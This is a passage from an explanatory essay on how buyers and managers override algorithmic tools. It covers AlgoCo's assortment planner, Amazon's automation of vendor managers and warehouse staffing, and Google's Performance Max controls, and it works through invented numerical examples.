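In an invented example, a buyer needs 10,000 pairs of jeans and has a target keep rate of 75%. The predicted keep rates are 80% for skinny jeans, 76% for bootcut, 74% for straight and 60% for red jeans. The buyer allows at most 4,000 pairs of any style, then tries different minimum shares of red jeans.

| Minimum share of red | Skinny | Bootcut | Straight | Red | Predicted keep rate |
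|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 77.2% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 75.8% |
| 20% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 74.4% |
| 30% | 4,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 72.8% |

The first 1,000 red pairs replace straight jeans and lower the keep rate by 1.4 percentage points. If AlgoCo sends out each pair once, customers return 140 more pairs. The buyer can still meet the target with this many red jeans, but not if they make up 20% of the assortment. Going from 20% to 30% lowers the keep rate slightly more, by 1.6 points, because the red jeans now replace bootcut ones.

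Tapestry's allocators could see how a formula produced its number, but had no estimate of whether their own number would do better. AlgoCo's buyers got such an estimate each time they changed a constraint. The data scientists didn't argue about whether a constraint was sensible, and one regularly told buyers, "Let's put it in and see." When buyers tried a 10% minimum for red, they found that it lowered the predicted results.

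A constraint may be right even if it lowers the predicted result. The tool predicted results from past sales, so it could easily underrate a colour that was just coming into fashion. The buyer might also expect customers to tire of receiving only blue jeans, and this season's keep rate may not reflect that. The table helps the buyer decide by showing how much the red jeans have to be worth in other ways to justify the constraint.

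In Stanford HAI's *Melissa Valentine* (2023), a profile of her research, Valentine says that buyers used AI to test their intuitions and sometimes found that their decisions had been wrong. But the two papers mostly describe predicted results. They don't compare sales from the tool's plans with sales from buyers' spreadsheet plans, so they can't show how often the buyers' intuitions were wrong.

### What buyers knew and what they couldn't see

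Some constraints came from facts the tool lacked. When the buyer of men's trousers and jeans first tried it, the tool recommended certain styles in only some leg lengths. The data scientists suspected the pattern was real, because shorter and taller customers might prefer different styles. The buyer agreed that this was a valid question, but she bought every style in all lengths for practical reasons, including her negotiations with suppliers. The data scientists changed the tool to fit her practice and left the question for later.

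Other buyers thought in other categories, such as the silhouette of a dress. The data scientists added whatever categories they asked for, including brand, print and fit. This gave buyers more control, but it also gave the company a record of their preferences. Managers could previously see only whether a buyer had met the targets, but AlgoCo could now also measure how much each buyer's preference for bootcut or red jeans was expected to cost.

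Buyers could still change the output. When Valentine returned, she watched a team project the recommendations on a screen and go through them together. They removed some styles because the company wanted to buy less from the supplier that made them, and swapped others because they had a more pastel palette in mind for the season. The supplier limit would probably have been better entered as a constraint, so that the tool could find the best replacements. A vision for the season, such as a pastel palette, is harder to express as a percentage.

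Customers over 50 kept more of what they received, so a tool that maximised the overall keep rate would favour styles for them. To prevent this, the data scientists divided customers into age groups. They ran this division "behind the scenes" because earlier attempts to make buyers plan for separate groups of customers had failed by making the work too complicated. The data scientists or the buying directors could change the division without the buyers having to do anything.

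This spared buyers a lot of work, but it limited what they could inspect. Suppose the data scientists replace the age groups with groups based on taste, and the recommended number of black dresses falls by half. A buyer who sees only the constraints and the predicted keep rate can't tell whether demand has changed or the calculation has. The tool could prevent this confusion by showing the change in groups next to the recommendation, and buyers still wouldn't have to plan for each group.

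### Why the buyers didn't resist

Valentine and her colleagues saw little resistance from the buyers, and most of the buying organisation adopted the tool within the first 10 months. They attribute this to the data scientists' approach of watching the buyers plan before designing anything, testing early versions with them, and letting them keep control of their own decisions. Tapestry's allocators likewise put more trust in a model that colleagues had helped develop, but AlgoCo's buyers could also change what the algorithm did.

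Experimenting with the tool may also have helped buyers judge when to rely on it. *Supporting the Problem-Solving Loop* (2020), a paper on software that lets people take part in an optimisation, cites a study in which feedback about how the software reached its solution led people to trust it too much. Letting them manipulate the solutions led to trust that better matched the software's performance.

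The tool also saved buyers weeks of tedious calculation, and they might have liked it for that alone. The study can't separate this effect from the effect of involving buyers in the design. Widespread use also doesn't prove that buyers relied on the tool appropriately.

AlgoCo was also an unusual company. It employed over 100 data scientists, used more than 100 algorithms, and had a chief algorithms officer who reported directly to the chief executive. The researchers chose it because it had a record of introducing algorithms successfully. Valentine and colleagues point out that people who take a job at such a company may be more open to new technology than buyers elsewhere. The buyers also had relatively high status, and earlier research found that such groups are more likely to gain skills from new technology than to lose them. A buyer at a traditional chain who has just seen colleagues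 lose their jobs might accept the same tool less readily, even if the data scientists consult them carefully.

The planners kept their jobs but lost much of their part in planning the assortment. The tool, which the data scientists had designed for buyers, automated many of the calculations that planners used to do. By the end of the study, buyers were making plans in meetings with no planners present. Planners told the researchers that they were busier than ever, partly with new work on the company's data.

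### When a buyer's job became a constraint

AlgoCo had divided its buying among buyers because nobody could plan the whole assortment alone. For example, when sales of plus-size tops grew too large for one buyer, managers gave woven tops to one person and knitwear to another. They didn't discuss whether this would affect what the company bought.

The company's British team had separate buyers for workwear and casualwear, while its American women's team divided clothes by type, such as tops and bottoms. Valentine asked a data scientist whether the tool would recommend different stock depending on how the company divided its clothes. He thought it almost certainly would, and said the company could measure which did better.

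Suppose a knitwear buyer and a jeans buyer must each buy 10,000 items, with no more than 5,000 of any style. The knitwear buyer has two styles, with predicted keep rates of 80% and 66%. The jeans buyer has three, at 78%, 76% and 74%. These figures are again invented, as are those in the table, which compares planning for each buyer separately with two ways of planning for both together.

| How the tool plans | Knitwear | Jeans | Items kept | Predicted keep rate |
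|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each buyer | 10,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 75.0% |
| Together, with at least 8,000 knitwear items | 8,000 | 12,000 | 15,160 | 75.8% |
| Together, with no minimum | 5,000 | 15,000 | 15,400 | 77.0% |

When the two buyers plan separately, the knitwear buyer has to buy 5,000 items of a weak style while the jeans buyer has no room for a better one. The company loses 400 sales by fixing the division between them, and 240 by guaranteeing the knitwear buyer 8,000 items. Each buyer's right to decide on a fixed number of items has become a constraint, like the minimum share of red, and the company can now measure how many sales it loses by keeping it.

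In AlgoCo's own tests, plans that ignored the boundaries between buyers had better predicted results than the separate plans combined. This is mathematically expected, because the tool can always keep the separate plans if it finds nothing better. The papers give no figures for how much better the joint plans would do in practice. Some of the predicted gain could disappear, because a wider search gives the tool more chances to pick a style whose past keep rate was high by luck.

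The loss of variety may also outweigh the benefit of a higher keep rate. A customer who likes the company's jeans may want a jumper to go with them, and a plan with 15,000 pairs of jeans and 5,000 jumpers could disappoint her. But fixed jobs had drawbacks too. Managers worried that separate men's and women's teams overlooked androgynous styles, and that buyers who each covered one type of product chose clothes for the average customer, which served the youngest and oldest customers badly.

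Data scientists and merchandisers had disagreed about these boundaries before the tool existed. When the women's department became too large, the data scientists wanted to divide it by customers' age, which predicted the keep rate better than any other fact about them. The merchandisers doubted that age made much difference to what customers wanted, and because the department was theirs, they divided it by price.

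### Who may override a shared plan

After seeing the tool's results, the data scientists proposed combining each team's purchases and targets and letting the tool plan for the whole team. They called this "rolling up the leaf node", because they pictured the company as a tree with individual buyers as the leaves. The manager of the plus-size team agreed to try it. Her buyers would review the team's plan together, without individual purchase targets, and their jobs might change each season with the recommendations. If the tool recommended many more jeans, for example, the team might appoint a jeans buyer for that season.

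AlgoCo also began to reorganise its data, which had been grouped by buying team. A blouse, for example, was recorded as a purchase by the blouse team. With labels such as "green" or a supplier's name, the same blouse could belong to many groups at once, and the tool could plan across any of them.

These changes were slow. A year after the main fieldwork, the company had not reorganised its buying department or decided how to judge buyers who shared a plan. One of the data scientists had left for another company that intended to plan for whole departments at once.

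When each buyer had a separate plan, a jeans buyer who insisted on red jeans mainly risked missing her own target. In a shared plan, the same constraint can lower the whole team's result or take items away from a colleague. The knitwear buyer's minimum of 8,000 items could reflect good judgment about what customers want or just a wish to keep a large budget, and the predicted keep rate doesn't show which.

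It would make sense for a company to let any buyer enter a fact that makes a plan impossible, such as a supplier going out of business. A minimum for one buyer's products favors that buyer over colleagues, so the team's manager is better placed to approve it, after seeing the predicted cost and the buyer's reasons. Buyers would still need a say, since they know the products and have to negotiate the purchases.

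The company would also have to change whom it holds responsible. If the tool cuts knitwear from 10,000 items to 5,000 for the good of the team, it would be unfair to judge the knitwear buyer against the old revenue target. But if only the team has a target, nobody may feel responsible for a bad jumper. In *Reimagining Work*, a set of workshop slides from 2026, Valentine was still asking how companies can combine the large decisions that suit algorithms with the small ones that people need for review and accountability.

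## Amazon's gradual withdrawal of its buyers' right to override

Amazon's buyers gradually lost the freedom to override their software's decisions, whereas AlgoCo's buyers gained new ways to steer theirs. Amazon calls its buyers vendor managers. A vendor manager who worked with the detergent brand Tide, for example, decided how much detergent each warehouse needed and when, negotiated the price and placed the orders.

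### From predictions to targets

Amazon's leaders began asking in 2012 whether people needed to do the buyers' work, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from Alex Kantrowitz's book *Always Day One*. Ralf Herbrich, who joined that year as director of machine learning, worked on automating it. Textbook methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products that sold in large numbers, but Amazon had 20 million products, many of which sold only occasionally. Herbrich's team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing them with what staff had ordered.

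Once the forecasts were good enough, Amazon showed them as advice in the vendor managers' ordering tools. In 2015 it named the programme Hands off the Wheel, and senior executives soon set high targets for the share of decisions that retail staff should leave entirely to the software.

Bloomberg's *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, published in 2018, describes how overrides became harder. At first, if a brand told Amazon about an upcoming advertising campaign, a manager could easily increase the order. As the software became more accurate, Amazon increasingly discouraged such changes. Managers had to justify each one, and the push to automate made them reluctant to try. Some changes also needed approval from a category manager, who ran a whole area of the business.

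Software also took over part of the negotiating. Suppliers who wanted to offer a "lightning deal", a short sale on a popular product, used to call their vendor manager. By about 2016 they entered the offer in an online portal, which determined whether Amazon wanted the deal and how many units it would buy.

A target for how many decisions managers leave to the software measures their adherence to it. A manager who hears about a campaign may then have to choose between meeting the target and ordering enough stock.

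### What having to justify an override does

Writing a justification takes time and invites questions, so buyers will drop the changes they care least about. Many of these deserve to go, as Goodwin's experiment with written reasons suggests. But buyers may also drop useful changes that are hard to explain. Suppose a buyer would make 100 changes a month if nobody asked for reasons:

| Basis for the change | Made freely | Made if the buyer must justify them | Profit from each |
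|---|---|---|---|
| No real information | 60 | 10 | −$20 |
| A campaign the brand has confirmed | 10 | 10 | $300 |
| A hunch based on experience | 30 | 5 | $50 |
| **Total profit** | **$3,300** | **$3,050** | |

In this invented example, the rule prevents 50 careless changes but still costs the company $250, because it also stops buyers from acting on 25 useful hunches. If each hunch were worth only $10, the rule would raise profit by $750, and it would break even if each were worth $40.

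The company could easily miss the loss. The average override earns $33 without the rule and $122 with it, so a manager who looks only at the overrides buyers still make will think the rule is very successful. To learn about the overrides buyers no longer make, the company could let them record the quantity they would have ordered, without having to defend it or changing the actual order.

Blame makes the problem worse. Suppose a supplier hints that a pop star may soon wear its trainers. The buyer puts the chance at 60%, and a larger order would earn an extra $10,000 if it happens and lose $4,000 if it doesn't, so the company would gain $4,400 on average. But a buyer who gets little credit for being right, and has to explain a written decision if wrong, may well follow the software, since nobody will ask them to explain that choice.

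A company can also use the recorded reasons to improve the model. If buyers cite advertising campaigns for 200 overrides in three months, the company can add campaign dates to the software's data, and buyers will no longer need to make those changes by hand. This only works if someone reads the reasons and sorts them into categories. The companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did not do this effectively, and neither Bloomberg nor Kantrowitz reports whether Amazon did. A company that discourages overrides too strongly will also collect fewer reasons to learn from.

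### White socks in 58,000 colours

Some of the software's errors had to be fixed by correcting its data. A second excerpt in TheWrap from Kantrowitz's book describes how Amazon's system failed to forecast some basic fashion products. Herbrich thought white socks should be easy to forecast, and ordered a review of the data. The reviewers found 58,000 colour categories, because the data contained spelling mistakes and non-standard spellings. Once Amazon standardised the colours, the forecasts returned to normal.

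Misspelt colours can distort forecasts if software uses the sales of similar products to forecast each one. Suppose Amazon sells 100 kinds of white sock, each selling 50 pairs a week on average, typically give or take 20. An average of all 100 will typically be off by about 20/√100 = 2 pairs. If labels such as "wht" and "whtie" split the socks into 25 groups of four, each group's average will typically be off by 20/√4 = 10. Some groups will be too high and others too low, so the total for white socks can look right while many individual forecasts are wrong.

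A buyer who sees only a forecast of 62 pairs of socks, and expects to sell 50, can type in 50, but that corrects the forecast for only one product and one week. If the buyer can also see that the software has filed the sock under "wht", they can correct the forecasts for the whole group, including next week's.

Herbrich told Kantrowitz that vendor managers' work had moved from deciding how many units to buy to diagnosing which inputs were wrong. If so, Amazon replaced some of their output overrides with input overrides. But output overrides could also have helped to find the fault. If dozens of managers had changed their sock forecasts in the same week, someone might have checked the sock data sooner.

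### The case for replacing buyers

The main argument for automation was scale. Herbrich said that a vendor manager could once handle a few hundred products and now worked with 10,000 to 100,000, though an Amazon spokesperson said these numbers were only an example. If each manager handled 500 products, 20 million products would require 40,000 managers. If each handled 50,000, 400 managers would be enough, but reviewing every product once in a 40-hour week would leave them about three seconds for each.

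No company could have people carefully review every one of these orders. That is a good reason to automate most of them, but it doesn't justify making it hard for managers to change the few they know something about.

Neil Ackerman, a former Amazon general manager, argued more broadly that traditional buyers listen to a sales pitch, usually buy the wrong amount and then repeat the cycle, and that algorithms are better at anything so predictable. His argument is most convincing for products like detergent. But a brand's first big campaign doesn't repeat a past pattern, and the software can't account for it until somebody enters it.

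Automation can also make mistakes larger, because an error in shared software can affect the whole company, not just one buyer's suppliers. Amazon Science's *reMARS revisited* describes a talk by two executives on the "hands-off-the-wheel" system that decides what to buy, how much and where to put it. One of them, Salal Humair, told Amazon Science that changing the overall forecast by a few percentage points moves several warehouses' worth of products.

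Amazon has published no controlled comparison of this software with its vendor managers. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, told Bloomberg that the numbers showed the software was "a better model". Kwon had no obvious reason to flatter it, since she had described elsewhere how it took away part of the job. But the numbers could have been misleading. The team's simulations replayed past orders, which don't include sales lost to stockouts, and the formula that did best in them may have done so partly by luck.

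Bloomberg reports another comparison that impressed people inside Amazon. In sales meetings, 15-person teams that managed a retail category saw that one person from the marketplace, where outside merchants sell their own goods, had achieved faster growth. The marketplace's operating margin was 10%, against 5% for the retail business. This is weak evidence on whether software buys better than people, because Amazon had passed the buying to the outside merchants, who chose the products, set the prices and took the losses on unsold stock.

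Controlled trials of ordering software exist, but they don't show what a knowledgeable buyer could have added, which the randomised trials with car-parts buyers did measure. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports three trials at a large, unnamed online retailer that compared new ordering software with the software already in use. In one trial, the new software cut stock by 15.2% with no clear change in the reward it was designed to maximise. In the other two, it raised the reward by 3.5% and 2.7% but held more stock. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022) reports a randomised trial in which an ordering algorithm held about 12% less stock.

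Automation need not make orders unreadable. *DeepStock* (2026) describes software that Alibaba has extended to all of the internationally sourced SKUs it sells from its own stock on its Tmall platform, and 87% of the domestic ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the software learns a target stock level for each product and calculates

order = max(0, target − stock on hand or on its way).

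If the target is 500 units and Alibaba has 380 on hand or on the way, it orders 120. An operator may not know why the neural network chose 500, but can see whether the target or the stock count looks wrong. According to the survey, Alibaba held less stock for the same level of service, again compared with older software.

### Fewer buyers and less prestige

At a meeting about the automation targets, a vendor manager whom Kantrowitz calls Tim asked whether they should all find different jobs, since they were working themselves out of their current ones. People laughed, and the presenter eventually admitted that the programme would reduce human involvement. Tim later described a product category whose staff fell from 12 to three in two years.

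Amazon (2020) wrote that its purpose was to reassign people to building new products, not to eliminate jobs. Both could have happened, because Amazon was growing fast and many vendor managers became product or programme managers, who develop new products and services. Jeff Wilke, who ran the consumer business, said automation freed people from repetitive tasks to do inventive work. In 2018 Bloomberg reported a rare round of layoffs, and Amazon replied that it had more than 16,000 corporate jobs open.

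The former employees had mixed feelings. They were glad to hand over tedious spreadsheets, and Kantrowitz, who expected them to be sullen, found them matter-of-fact. Part of their pay was in Amazon stock, so they had a reason to welcome savings. But the job had been prestigious because vendor managers dealt with famous brands and decided what to buy. Kwon said that deciding what to order for a big holiday was "slowly getting taken away too". People who found good jobs afterwards may be more willing to talk about the change than people who didn't.

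Reassignment is harder to promise while Amazon is cutting its office staff. Quartz reported in June 2025 that employees were demoralised by a memo from the chief executive, Andy Jassy, about AI and the company's future. That October, Amazon announced that it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs, or 4% of its office workforce, according to *Everyone thinks AI is replacing factory workers* (Roytburg, 2025). These company-wide figures don't show how many buyers lost their jobs, or whether software took over their work.

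### From advice to enforcement in the warehouses

Amazon's warehouse managers, who decide how many people work at each station, have had a similar experience. Bloomberg Businessweek described an earlier staffing tool, AutoFlow, in 2021. To build it, Amazon brought warehouse staff who planned staffing in spreadsheets to Seattle, where engineers turned their methods into software. Early versions recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another.

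In spring 2019, executives told managers at a large warehouse near Seattle to rely on AutoFlow and mostly refrain from overriding it. They were to let the software fail so that its developers could learn. AutoFlow sent workers to new stations after small changes in demand, then sent them back a couple of hours later. "My team would operate better than the software," said Evan Shobe, who ran the warehouse's shipping department. The software improved with time.

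This makes some sense. If managers quietly correct every bad recommendation, the developers may never see what it would have led to. But they could learn the same thing from uncorrected recommendations on a few shifts or stations, without making a whole warehouse run worse than its managers could have run it.

In July 2026, Business Insider reported on internal documents and Slack messages about a newer tool, Full Facility Load Balancing. The tool rechecks staffing about every three minutes and recommends moving workers to busier places. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), the documents include an estimate that the tool could save nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. That is about $28 an hour, so the dollar figure may include little besides labour costs. Amazon called the figures inaccurate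 and said they came from hypothetical models.

Managers kept overriding the tool or asking engineers to switch it off. They complained that it reacted too strongly to brief dips in the number of packages, took workers away from urgent jobs and left packages circling the warehouse, according to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the Business Insider report. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, one manager asked for it to stop immediately, and a product manager suspended it within minutes.

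Some of the managers' reasons were less good. The documents also describe overstaffing and managers who altered time records to hide hours. One manager asked whether the tool took into account that a tall, heavy man was better at a certain task than a small woman of 67. Managers' knowledge of differences in ability is real private information, but a company has good reason not to let managers or software infer ability from age and size.

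Amazon concluded in one document that good recommendations were not enough, because manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best model. "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026," according to a planning document quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026). Amazon said the story's premise was wrong. It said it was testing the tools at a small number of American sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the quotations came from an early planning document and a Slack channel with only a few managers.

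The reply may describe the pilot accurately, but it doesn't rule out stricter control later, and Amazon had already tested enforcement at least once. The reports therefore show that Amazon planned to move from advice to enforcement and had made a first attempt, but not that it had completed the change across its warehouses.

Another document argued that Amazon couldn't measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. When a manager overrides a recommendation, Amazon does lose the chance to see how it would have turned out, but if it enforced every recommendation, it couldn't learn whether the managers' choices would have been better. Amazon could enforce the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and compare late packages and labour hours with the other shifts. Instead, one of its measures of success for 2026 was a fall in manual interventions, which means higher adherence.

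### Limits for outside sellers

Amazon offers the merchants on its marketplace more control than its own buyers. *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (Westmoreland, 2026) announced software that can restock products and adjust prices around the clock, within limits the seller sets and with a full record of its actions. A seller might, for instance, forbid any price below $12. Sellers own the stock and bear the loss if the software makes a mistake, so Amazon would find it hard to deny them a say, whereas its vendor managers are spending Amazon's money.

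Other companies now face the same choice in negotiations. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that AI agents already negotiate contracts with suppliers, and that companies still have to work out how much authority to give them. A buyer could set the highest price and the largest quantity an agent may accept, and require it to ask before exceeding either limit. At Amazon, suppliers who used the lightning-deal portal had no vendor manager to appeal to.

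## Advertising buyers and Google's Performance Max

Amazon's vendor managers could doubt the accuracy of its ordering software, but they had little reason to think it worked against their employer, because Amazon built it for its own use. Advertising buyers may also have reason to doubt that a tool serves their interests, because the company that supplies it often sells the advertising too. Over a million advertisers use Google's Performance Max, according to *Channel performance and more reporting coming to Performance Max* (Akabas, 2025).

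Suppose an advertising buyer for a shoe shop has $1,000 a day to spend with Google. With ordinary campaigns, the buyer sets separate budgets for Google Search and YouTube, chooses which searches to bid on and writes the ads. With Performance Max, the buyer gives Google the $1,000 budget, a goal, and text, pictures and videos for the ads. The goal is usually to get as many conversions as possible. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase. The buyer can add a target, such as an average cost of $50 per conversion.

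*Explaining Performance Max* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Google's systems decide, for each available placement, whether to bid, how much to bid, and which text and pictures to combine. The ads can appear on Google services such as Search, YouTube, Gmail and Maps, on search partners (other companies' search sites), and on the Display Network (other companies' websites and apps). The buyer can suggest an audience, such as people who visited the shop's website, but Google treats this as a hint and may show the ads to anyone.

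When Google opened Performance Max to all advertisers in November 2021, buyers could see which audiences influenced results most and which texts and pictures worked best together. In *Performance Max campaigns launch to all advertisers*, Indacochea (2021) told buyers to steer the automation by supplying good material and their knowledge of likely customers. Buyers could therefore change some of the tool's inputs but had very little control over how it used them.

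### What buyers complained about

Buyers' most basic complaint was that they didn't know where their money went. AdExchanger's *Advertisers Finally Win Key Transparency Concessions From Google’s Performance Max* describes five years of buyers requesting reports from a "black box". A buyer who spent $30,000 in a month and got 600 sales couldn't tell how much had gone to YouTube and how much to Search.

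Some Performance Max spending went on ads to customers who were probably coming anyway. Someone who types a shop's name into Google is likely to find the shop without an ad. Retailers spent millions bidding on their own trademarks before Google added controls for this in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Google lets some PMax advertisers switch off Search partners and Display*.

Buyers also disliked some of the places their ads appeared. Search partners had a reputation for including sites that brands considered unsuitable, and Google withheld data on where those ads ran. David Dweck of the agency Go Fish Digital described search partners and the Display Network as leftover advertising space that Performance Max forced buyers to accept. PPC Land cites industry research that put revenue per dollar of advertising 37% lower on search partners than on Google Search.

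Agencies also have to explain results to clients. If the cost per sale rises from $40 to $55, the client will want to know why. Rivals may have raised their bids, the tool may have moved money to a weaker channel, or the shop's payment page may have stopped working. An agency that sees only the total can't tell which of these happened.

### Finding the cause and changing the result

An agency that can't explain a higher cost needs to diagnose the problem, and may not need to override anything. For example, the shoe shop's ads may be missing from Maps because nobody entered its address. Google's report on each channel now flags this, and the buyer can add the address. But a client that refuses to advertise on gambling sites needs control over where its ads appear, even if those sites perform well and a report shows the results clearly.

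Google didn't always give buyers reporting and control at the same time. Buyers could exclude brand searches in 2023 but didn't get a full report on which searches had triggered their ads until 2025. Google added search partners to its channel report in November 2025 but didn't let any advertisers switch them off until mid-2026, and then only a few. PPC Land reports that Google refused to give buyers at three agencies access to the new checkboxes, while others found them in their accounts without notice.

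The table lists the main additions before October 2026, based on Akabas, Rijo, PPC Land and Google's *New Performance Max steering and reporting updates coming in 2026*.

| Added | Control or report | What it lets a buyer do | What it leaves hidden or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brand exclusions | Keep ads off searches for chosen brands, including the advertiser's own | How many of those searchers would have bought anyway |
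| 2025 | Negative keywords for each campaign | Block searches that contain chosen words | Has no effect on YouTube or Gmail |
| 2025 | Search terms report | See which searches triggered ads | Why the tool bid on them |
| 2025 | Channel report | See cost, clicks and conversions for each channel | What another $100 would earn there |
| 2025 | Fuller asset report | See impressions, clicks and cost for each text, picture or video | Whether a different picture would have sold more |
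| 2025 | Text guidelines | Ban up to 25 terms and set 40 rules for text that Google's AI writes | Which permitted wording the AI will choose |
| 2026 | Placement exclusions for the whole account | Block a site or video once for several campaign types | Unsuitable sites that nobody has listed |
| 2026 | Customer-list exclusions | Avoid paying to reach existing customers | New customers who would have come without an ad |

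Most of these controls let a buyer rule out things the tool might do, but not choose a particular placement or bid. A buyer who wants to do that still needs another type of campaign.

Overrides can also disrupt the tool. Google's *About the channel performance report for Performance Max* warns that frequent changes can put a campaign back into a learning phase, and advises waiting one or two weeks after a significant change. A buyer who adjusts a campaign every week may never see settled results.

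### When a channel report misleads

More information can lead to worse overrides. Suppose the report shows that Search cost $600 and brought in $3,600, while YouTube cost $400 and brought in $1,200. Search earned $6 per dollar spent and YouTube $3, so the buyer wants to move $100 from YouTube to Search. But the shop's ads may already reach nearly everyone who searches for running shoes. If another $100 on Search would bring in only $150, and the last $100 on YouTube brought in $250, the move would lower revenue by $100.

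Akabas makes this argument for Google, saying that a channel's average return is an incomplete measure, especially over a short period. The argument is sound, but the channel report doesn't include the $150 or the $250, so the buyer has to either trust that the tool has estimated them well or run a test.

Knowing how much advertising is left to buy would help buyers judge a recommendation to raise the budget. *What Google's new Performance Max controls mean for advertisers*, a practitioner's article in Search Engine Land, complained that advertisers could not see what percentage of the available search or shopping ads an account had won. A recommendation to raise the shoe shop's budget deserves more suspicion if the shop already appears in 90% of relevant searches than if it appears in 20%.

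### Limits on where the money goes

In October 2026, Google began letting buyers rank channels as high or low priority and cap the low-priority ones at a percentage of the daily budget. These caps are constraints, like the minimum shares that AlgoCo's buyers set. *Channel prioritization* (Rijo, 2026) explains how they work. The shoe shop's buyer could give Google's own services high priority, and cap search partners at 5% of the $1,000 daily budget and the Display Network at 10%. If Google's services use $900, the other two can share the remaining $100, but search partners can get no more than about $50. If Google's services use the full $1,000, the others get nothing.

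The ranking generally has no effect if a campaign has a cost target and enough budget to buy every placement that meets it. A cap still applies, but Google calls its caps "best-effort" and says spending may occasionally exceed them. Google's advertising liaison, Ginny Marvin, has said that buyers can set search partners to 0% (Rijo, 2026, *Google Ads lets PMax advertisers set Search partner spend to 0%*). The controls were still rolling out in December (Nordqvist, 2026, *Google Ads gives marketers a way to limit spending on secondary channels*).

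Performance Max treats Search, YouTube, Maps, Gmail and Discover as a single channel when a buyer moves money between channels, so the buyer can move money away from other companies' sites but not from YouTube to Search. Google has tested a finer control. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Channel Settings Prioritization Slider (Alpha Test)* (2026) describes a slider that lets a buyer accept a higher or lower cost per conversion on each channel, including YouTube.

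Google also makes changes that buyers can't control. In November 2026 it updated its help page to say that Performance Max may leave brand searches to the advertiser's separate Search campaigns (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Ads Performance Max Campaigns Filters Navigational & Brand Queries*). Many buyers had wanted fewer ads on such searches. But Google provided no setting, report or date for the change (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Performance Max may stop serving brand searches*). A shop with no separate campaign for its name might lose those ads without knowing it.

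### Attributed and additional sales

None of these reports shows how many sales the advertising caused. An attributed sale is one that Google credits to an ad, for example because the customer clicked on it before buying. An additional sale is one that would not have happened without the ad. If a regular customer searches for the shop's name, clicks the ad and buys the shoes they had already chosen, the sale is attributed but not additional.

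Suppose the shoe company runs Performance Max for a month in 20 of its 40 sales regions, chosen at random, and stops it in the other 20. It spends $10,000 on the ads, and Google attributes 500 sales to them. The company's own records show 6,200 sales in the regions with ads and 6,000 in those without. If both groups would have sold the same amount without the ads, the ads added 200 sales. In a second test, the company stops only the ads on searches for its name and finds that those ads added 30 sales.

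| | Cost | Attributed sales | Cost per attributed sale | Additional sales | Cost per additional sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the company's name | $3,000 | 300 | $10 | 30 | $100 |
| All other ads | $7,000 | 200 | $35 | 170 | $41 |
| **Total** | **$10,000** | **500** | **$20** | **200** | **$50** |

If each sale earns $50 before advertising costs, the campaign only broke even, although counting every attributed sale gives a profit of $15,000. The ads on the company's name had the lowest cost per attributed sale but lost $1,500, while the others earned $1,500. A tool that optimises for low-cost attributed sales will therefore favour the wrong ads even if its predictions are perfect. Excluding the company's name would be a good override, although the reported average cost per sale would rise from $20 to $35.

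A test that stops ads in some regions and compares their sales with other regions needs a lot of sales. If chance alone often makes the two groups differ by 150 sales, a difference of 200 is weak evidence that the ads had an effect. The company also loses sales wherever it stops ads that work. Customers who see an ad in one region and buy in another can also distort the result.

Withholding ads from randomly chosen users instead of regions gives many more people to compare. The comparison has to include everyone assigned to each group, not just the people who saw an ad, because the tool shows ads to people who are likely to buy. Usually only the advertising platform can run a test on individual users, while a company can run a regional test itself and count the sales in its own records.

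Google offers its own tests. Google's *Think Week 2025 Product Announcements* (2025) promotes experiments that measure additional sales and need smaller budgets than before. Practical Ecommerce's *3 Performance Max Updates for 2026* lists experiments that compare Performance Max with another type of campaign, or that measure the effect of adding it to existing ones. The second kind can show whether Performance Max is merely being credited with sales that the advertiser's Search campaigns would have won. But if the experiment counts only sales attributed to ads, it still won't identify customers who would have come through an unpaid link.

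### Google's evidence and its interest

Google argues for automation on the grounds that customers move between search, video and email, and software can shift money between these channels at each auction, which no buyer could do by hand. At launch, Indacochea wrote that advertisers who used Performance Max saw 13% more conversions on average at a similar cost per conversion. Indacochea calls these conversions incremental, meaning additional, but cites only Google's data from July to September 2021. The post also includes success stories, such as that of the carmaker SAIC-MG, which got 39% more test-drive enquiries in Vietnam at a cost 83% below its account's average. The lower cost doesn't show how many of those people would have enquired anyway.

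Agencies provide some outside evidence, though it is mixed. Kaitlin McGrew of the agency PMG told reporters that several clients moved money into Performance Max after testing it against Shopping campaigns, raising their spending on it by 10% on average. Because those clients made a comparison first, their decision is stronger evidence than Google's success stories, but it is unclear from her account whether the tests measured additional sales. Matt Rubinstein of 829 Studios argues that Performance Max has little advantage over Google's other campaign types used together.

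Google earns money when advertisers spend more, whether or not they profit. If an advertiser gets 13% more conversions at the same cost each, it also pays Google about 13% more. This is a good deal only if the extra conversions wouldn't have happened anyway. But Google has a reason to care about advertisers' results, since those who lose money may leave, and OpenAI now sells advertising in ChatGPT. PPC Land interprets the new controls as a response to such competition. McGrew said the extra reports and controls had already led clients to spend more, so Google can profit from providing them too.

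A change that began on August 17, 2026 shows why Google's motives are hard to judge from outside. Some campaigns with limited budgets had been getting conversions for less than the buyer's target cost. According to Rijo, Google now moves their cost per conversion up towards the target. If the shoe shop had set a target of $50 but was paying $40, its $1,000 a day bought 25 conversions. At $50 it would buy 20, and Google would still receive $1,000. Google can fairly reply that the buyer had agreed to pay $50. The buyer can lower the target to $40, but must first notice the change.

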